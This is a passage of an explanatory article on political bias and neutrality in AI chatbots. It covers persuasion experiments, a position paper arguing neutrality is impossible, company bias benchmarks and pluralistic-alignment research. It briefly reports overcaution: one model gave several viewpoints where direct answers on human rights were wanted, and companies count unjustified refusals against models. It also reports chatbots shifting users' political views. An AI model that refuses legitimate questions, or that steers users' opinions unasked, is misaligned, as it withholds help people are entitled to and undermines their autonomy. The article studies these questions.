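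Fisher also told GeekWire that such chatbots could be "an interesting tool to bridge political divide." Her experiment offers some support for this, since chatbots drew people toward the other party's positions. But chatbots that shared a participant's politics pushed budgets further in that party's direction. Several speakers at the Hoover conference expected a market of models with different political values and a risk of echo chambers. If people choose models that agree with them, the chatbots' influence would widen the divide.

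Ordinary chatbots do not seem to narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions. The gap did not shrink after the chatbot conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' study, although it did in the deliberative polls they used for comparison.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. The chatbot reduced polarization most when it posed as a member of the other party who shared the participant's opinion. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, it reduced the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points, or about 11% of the starting gap.

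This reduced hostility without changing participants' own views on the issue, so persuasion may not be necessary. But nearly all of the effects had disappeared a month later. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they may not seek out such conversations.

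## How should an AI answer when people disagree about politics and values?

Fisher thinks an AI should usually set out the reasonable views on a contested question, and should admit its bias when it takes a side. She thinks it can't be fully neutral but can come closer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of mainly reporting results, and Fisher is the first of its twelve authors. She and her colleagues presented it as a talk in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

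### Is neutrality really impossible?

The political spectrum has no neutral point, not even the midpoint between left and right, because moderate views are political views too. A chatbot could still be impartial by describing left, right and moderate views without adopting any of them, much as a referee applies the same rules to both teams.

Silence isn't neutral either, according to the paper, because doing nothing favors whichever side is already stronger. For example, a third country that stays out of a conflict between unequal countries often helps the stronger one. Whether silence has this effect depends on the case. When a chatbot declines to recommend a candidate in a close race, it is hard to say who gains.

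Fisher and colleagues add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are partly hidden. But a system could still be neutral even if that is hard to verify. Researchers can also measure average effects, as Fisher did by randomly assigning people to chatbots. And if effects are too uncertain to establish neutrality, nobody can show that silence always helps the strong either.

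One step in the argument does show that complete neutrality is impossible. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, a point the paper takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Any system that treats all viewpoints equally therefore takes sides against people who think some viewpoints should not be heard. But this rules out only neutrality toward every possible view, which few people expect of a chatbot.

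The technical argument is about how developers build AI today. People choose the training data and rate answers during post-training, and their biases carry over into the model, sometimes by design. LLMs also pick words partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer in a given conversation. These difficulties don't prove that removing bias completely is impossible, and the paper itself calls doing so "an unsolved research challenge."

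The title therefore claims more than most of the arguments support, but the practical conclusion requires only that perfect neutrality be unattainable. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree," and Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce bias even if they can't eliminate it. Doing so respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. The paper also gives reasons against pursuing neutrality: many people prefer models that agree with them, companies have free speech rights, and including every side may mean including worse information.

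If neutrality comes in degrees, there must be a way to tell which of two answers is more neutral. This is easy when one answer gives both sides' best arguments and the other leaves a side out, but the paper offers no measure for closer cases.

### A definition that researchers could measure

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed such a measure a few months earlier in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under his rule for controversial questions, "maximum equal approval," the AI should give the answer that the largest possible share of each side would say fairly includes their view, as long as both sides approve at the same rate.

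Suppose a developer has three draft answers about school spending and surveys people who want more of it and people who want less:

| Draft | Approval among those who want more | Approval among those who want less |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% |

Stray's rule selects B, because A is lopsided and C satisfies few people on either side. Respondents judge whether each draft represents their view fairly, not whether they agree with it. With enough surveys, developers could train a model to predict these judgments and use its predictions in post-training, much as they already use human ratings.

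This definition avoids most of Fisher's objections. It doesn't require finding a midpoint or knowing anyone's intentions. It also allows a neutral answer to change people's minds, since a chatbot trained never to do so might hide good arguments or even lie. Stray accepts that the rule itself rests on a value, equal respect for people who disagree.

The neutrality paper comes close to accepting this kind of definition. Its discussion of alternative views acknowledges that some forms of neutrality may be possible if people accept that these forms rest on values such as tolerance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "neutrality" should mean.

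Stray's rule has practical limits. Somebody has to decide which groups count as sides, and he thinks surveying more than three to five groups may be impractical. In the most bitter disputes, partisans see even careful coverage as biased. Stray suggests that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side.

### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of neutrality, practical techniques that bring a system closer to neutrality without reaching it. Some apply to single answers, some to a whole system, and one to the full set of AI systems in use.

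| Technique | Applies to | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answer | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information, such as a minority's legal rights |
| Avoidance | Answer | Saying something related but not answering | Frustrates users and can still hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Answer | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Long answers that can make weak views look credible |
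| Output transparency | Answer | Labeling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | System | Treating all users and similar topics alike | No personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | System | Matching each user's own bias | Reinforces existing views |
| System transparency | System | Disclosing the system's biases | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | Having many systems with different biases | Contradictory answers and room for unsafe systems |

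Suppose someone asks what percentage of the budget should go to K-12 schools. A model using refusal would decline to answer. One using avoidance might reply, in the paper's example, that K-12 education serves students between 5 and 18. Even a relevant fact can introduce bias, because stating that schools currently get 30% may sound like an endorsement of that share.

With reasonable pluralism, the model might give reasons to spend more, such as smaller classes, and reasons to spend less, such as lower taxes. With output transparency, it could recommend spending more and add that this reflects a left-leaning preference for public services.

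The paper rates each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over the information they get). None passes on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency. No technique passes on both safety and user agency. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but they suggest that developers can't give users full control and full protection at once.

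Reflective neutrality, in which a chatbot echoes its user's views, is hardly neutral, because it favors one viewpoint in every conversation. The paper itself rates the technique as failing on fairness. In Fisher's experiment, chatbots that shared participants' politics pushed the participants' budgets further in that direction.

The paper includes a sample decision tree to help developers choose a technique for each answer. A factual question, such as where to vote, needs no approximation. A request to respond as a Republican calls for output transparency. A question about gun control, which has a few common positions, calls for reasonable pluralism. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the model would give partial information or avoid the question.

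The tree also separates good-faith questions from bad-faith ones. Monitaur's show notes say Fisher illustrated the difference with Area 51, a secretive US military site that features in many conspiracy theories. In the paper's examples, a user who asks for the arguments for and against a conspiracy theory is asking in good faith and should get both. A user who asks how much longer "they" can keep it secret is asking in bad faith and should get a refusal or an indirect reply. But a sincere believer might use the same words, so the model could easily misjudge the user's motives.

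### A nutrition label for political bias

Fisher and colleagues suggest putting system transparency into practice with a political nutrition label, like the one on packaged food. It would show where a system stands on each of several scales, such as economic issues, social issues and attitudes toward the establishment. It would also list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the makeup of the teams that developed and tested the model. Each system would need several labels, because biases differ between countries and languages.

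The paper does not settle who should write the label. A government could require one, as the US does for food, but a ruling party might then demand that the label include how much the model supports the party's leader. Independent groups would be harder for politicians to control, but they have little money and can't force companies to take part.

A label also works only if users correct for the bias it reveals, and in Fisher's experiment noticing a bias did not detectably change its influence. Reading the label before a conversation might help more, since advance warnings have reduced persuasion in other experiments.

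### How models answered in early 2025

Fisher and colleagues tested which techniques ten models used to respond to questions about voting, human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories, and to some harmful requests. All ten models have since been superseded. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without disclosing it about 21% of the time.

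The evidence behind these figures is thinner than it first appears. The paper describes 3,000 political opinion prompts, but its percentages correspond to only 149 answers per model, which would mean that GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 148 answers and R1 took sides in 31. GPT-4o also labeled all the answers, including its own. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its labels 75% of the time on average, but agreement ranged from 84% for political opinions to 50% for human rights.

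The researchers also chose the desired answers. They wanted direct answers on human rights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked overcautious when it gave several viewpoints on 69% of those questions. Their decision tree led to refusal for bad-faith questions about conspiracies, but they marked avoidance as the desired response, partly so that each technique would be correct for at least one task. R1 did best by that standard, avoiding 76% of these questions, while GPT-4o avoided none.

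Seven of the authors summarized the work for policymakers in a 2025 Stanford HAI brief, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*. It reports that open-source models, which anyone can download, were more biased overall. This is true on average, but the open-source OLMo 2 took sides on political opinions 2% of the time, compared with 6% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini.

### What AI companies measure now

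The US government has since required the AI it buys to be neutral. A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In December 2025, a memo told federal agencies to buy only AI that is truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, according to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. If Fisher is right, companies can meet the neutrality requirement only partly.

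The results in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) fit that view. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. A model then scored the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or stating political opinions as the AI's own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

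Anthropic uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one to defend Democratic health policy and one to defend the Republican alternative. A model counts as even-handed if it helps equally well with both. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs, the scores were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
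| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A Claude model did the grading, although GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still used the 1,350 pairs in September 2026. In October the company reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site tested two of the models on 36 pairs of its own and judged them even-handed on 34 to 36, but the sample is too small to confirm the 99%.

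Anthropic's main measure is closest to uniform neutrality, so a model can get a near-perfect score by treating opposing requests alike, even if it doesn't practice reasonable pluralism. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 95% but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges them substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

Journalists and academics have reached different conclusions about the same companies' models. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions for the Washington Post. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time.

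But *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, reports that OpenAI's GPT stood out for balance in a study of about 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues. Most of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The studies differed in country, questions and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. By Fisher's argument, the Swedish middle is also a political position, so models that land there are moderate but not neutral.

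Another approach, closer to Stray's proposal, is to ask users. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

Companies can now measure and reduce several kinds of bias, but they haven't settled which kind matters most. OpenAI and Anthropic both count unjustified refusals against a model, while Fisher lists refusal as a way to approximate neutrality. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias."

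### Pluralistic alignment beyond politics

People also disagree about religion, raising children and end-of-life care, and pluralistic alignment aims to accommodate those differences too. Fisher contributed to three papers on pluralistic alignment but led none of them.

Taylor Sorensen led *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, published in 2024, and Fisher was third of its twelve authors. It distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic, shown here with the question about school budgets:

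| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the full range of reasonable answers at once | Sets out the cases for more, less and unchanged spending |
| Steerable | Adopts a requested perspective | Answers as a fiscal conservative would |
| Distributional | Varies its answers in line with a population's views | Favors more spending in 60% of its answers if 60% of the public does |

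Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable. Reasonable pluralism is essentially the same idea applied to politics, and Fisher and colleagues call the two closely related. They define a reasonably pluralist output as the set of all reasonable viewpoints. They take the term from Rawls, who left "reasonable" deliberately vague, so developers still have to decide which views to include.

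Steerable pluralism resembles reflective neutrality when a model adopts its user's perspective, but a user can also ask for an opponent's perspective. Distributional pluralism uses the randomness that the neutrality paper treats as a problem. Each answer can be one-sided as long as the answers together reflect the population's views. This suits simulated opinion surveys better than conversation, because someone who asks only once may get only one side.

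*Modular Pluralism*, also from 2024, describes a way to build all three. Shangbin Feng led the project, and Fisher was fourth of seven authors. A main model works with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community, such as a political group or a region of the world. For an Overton answer, the small models each generate a comment on the question, and the main model combines the comments. For a steerable answer, the main model selects the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For a distributional answer, the system combines the small models' probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population.

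The method improved all three kinds of pluralism across six main models. If a community isn't represented, a developer can train another small model for it without changing the main one. But each small model learns from what a community has published, which may overrepresent its most vocal members.

Ordinary post-training can make pluralism harder. Monitaur's show notes for Fisher's interview mention design decisions that force models to favor majority opinions. Relatedly, Sorensen and colleagues found in *Spectrum Tuning* that post-training often made models worse at adapting to the examples they were given.

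Their remedy is to train the model further on series of answers, each from a single source, drawn from more than 90 tasks. Early in a series, the model has little information about the source, so it learns to spread its predictions over the plausible answers. As more answers appear, it narrows its predictions to fit that source. After seeing a voter's views on taxes and health care, for example, it should predict that voter's view on school spending, even if most people disagree. This training directly helps steerable and distributional pluralism but does less for Overton pluralism, which requires a single answer that covers several views.
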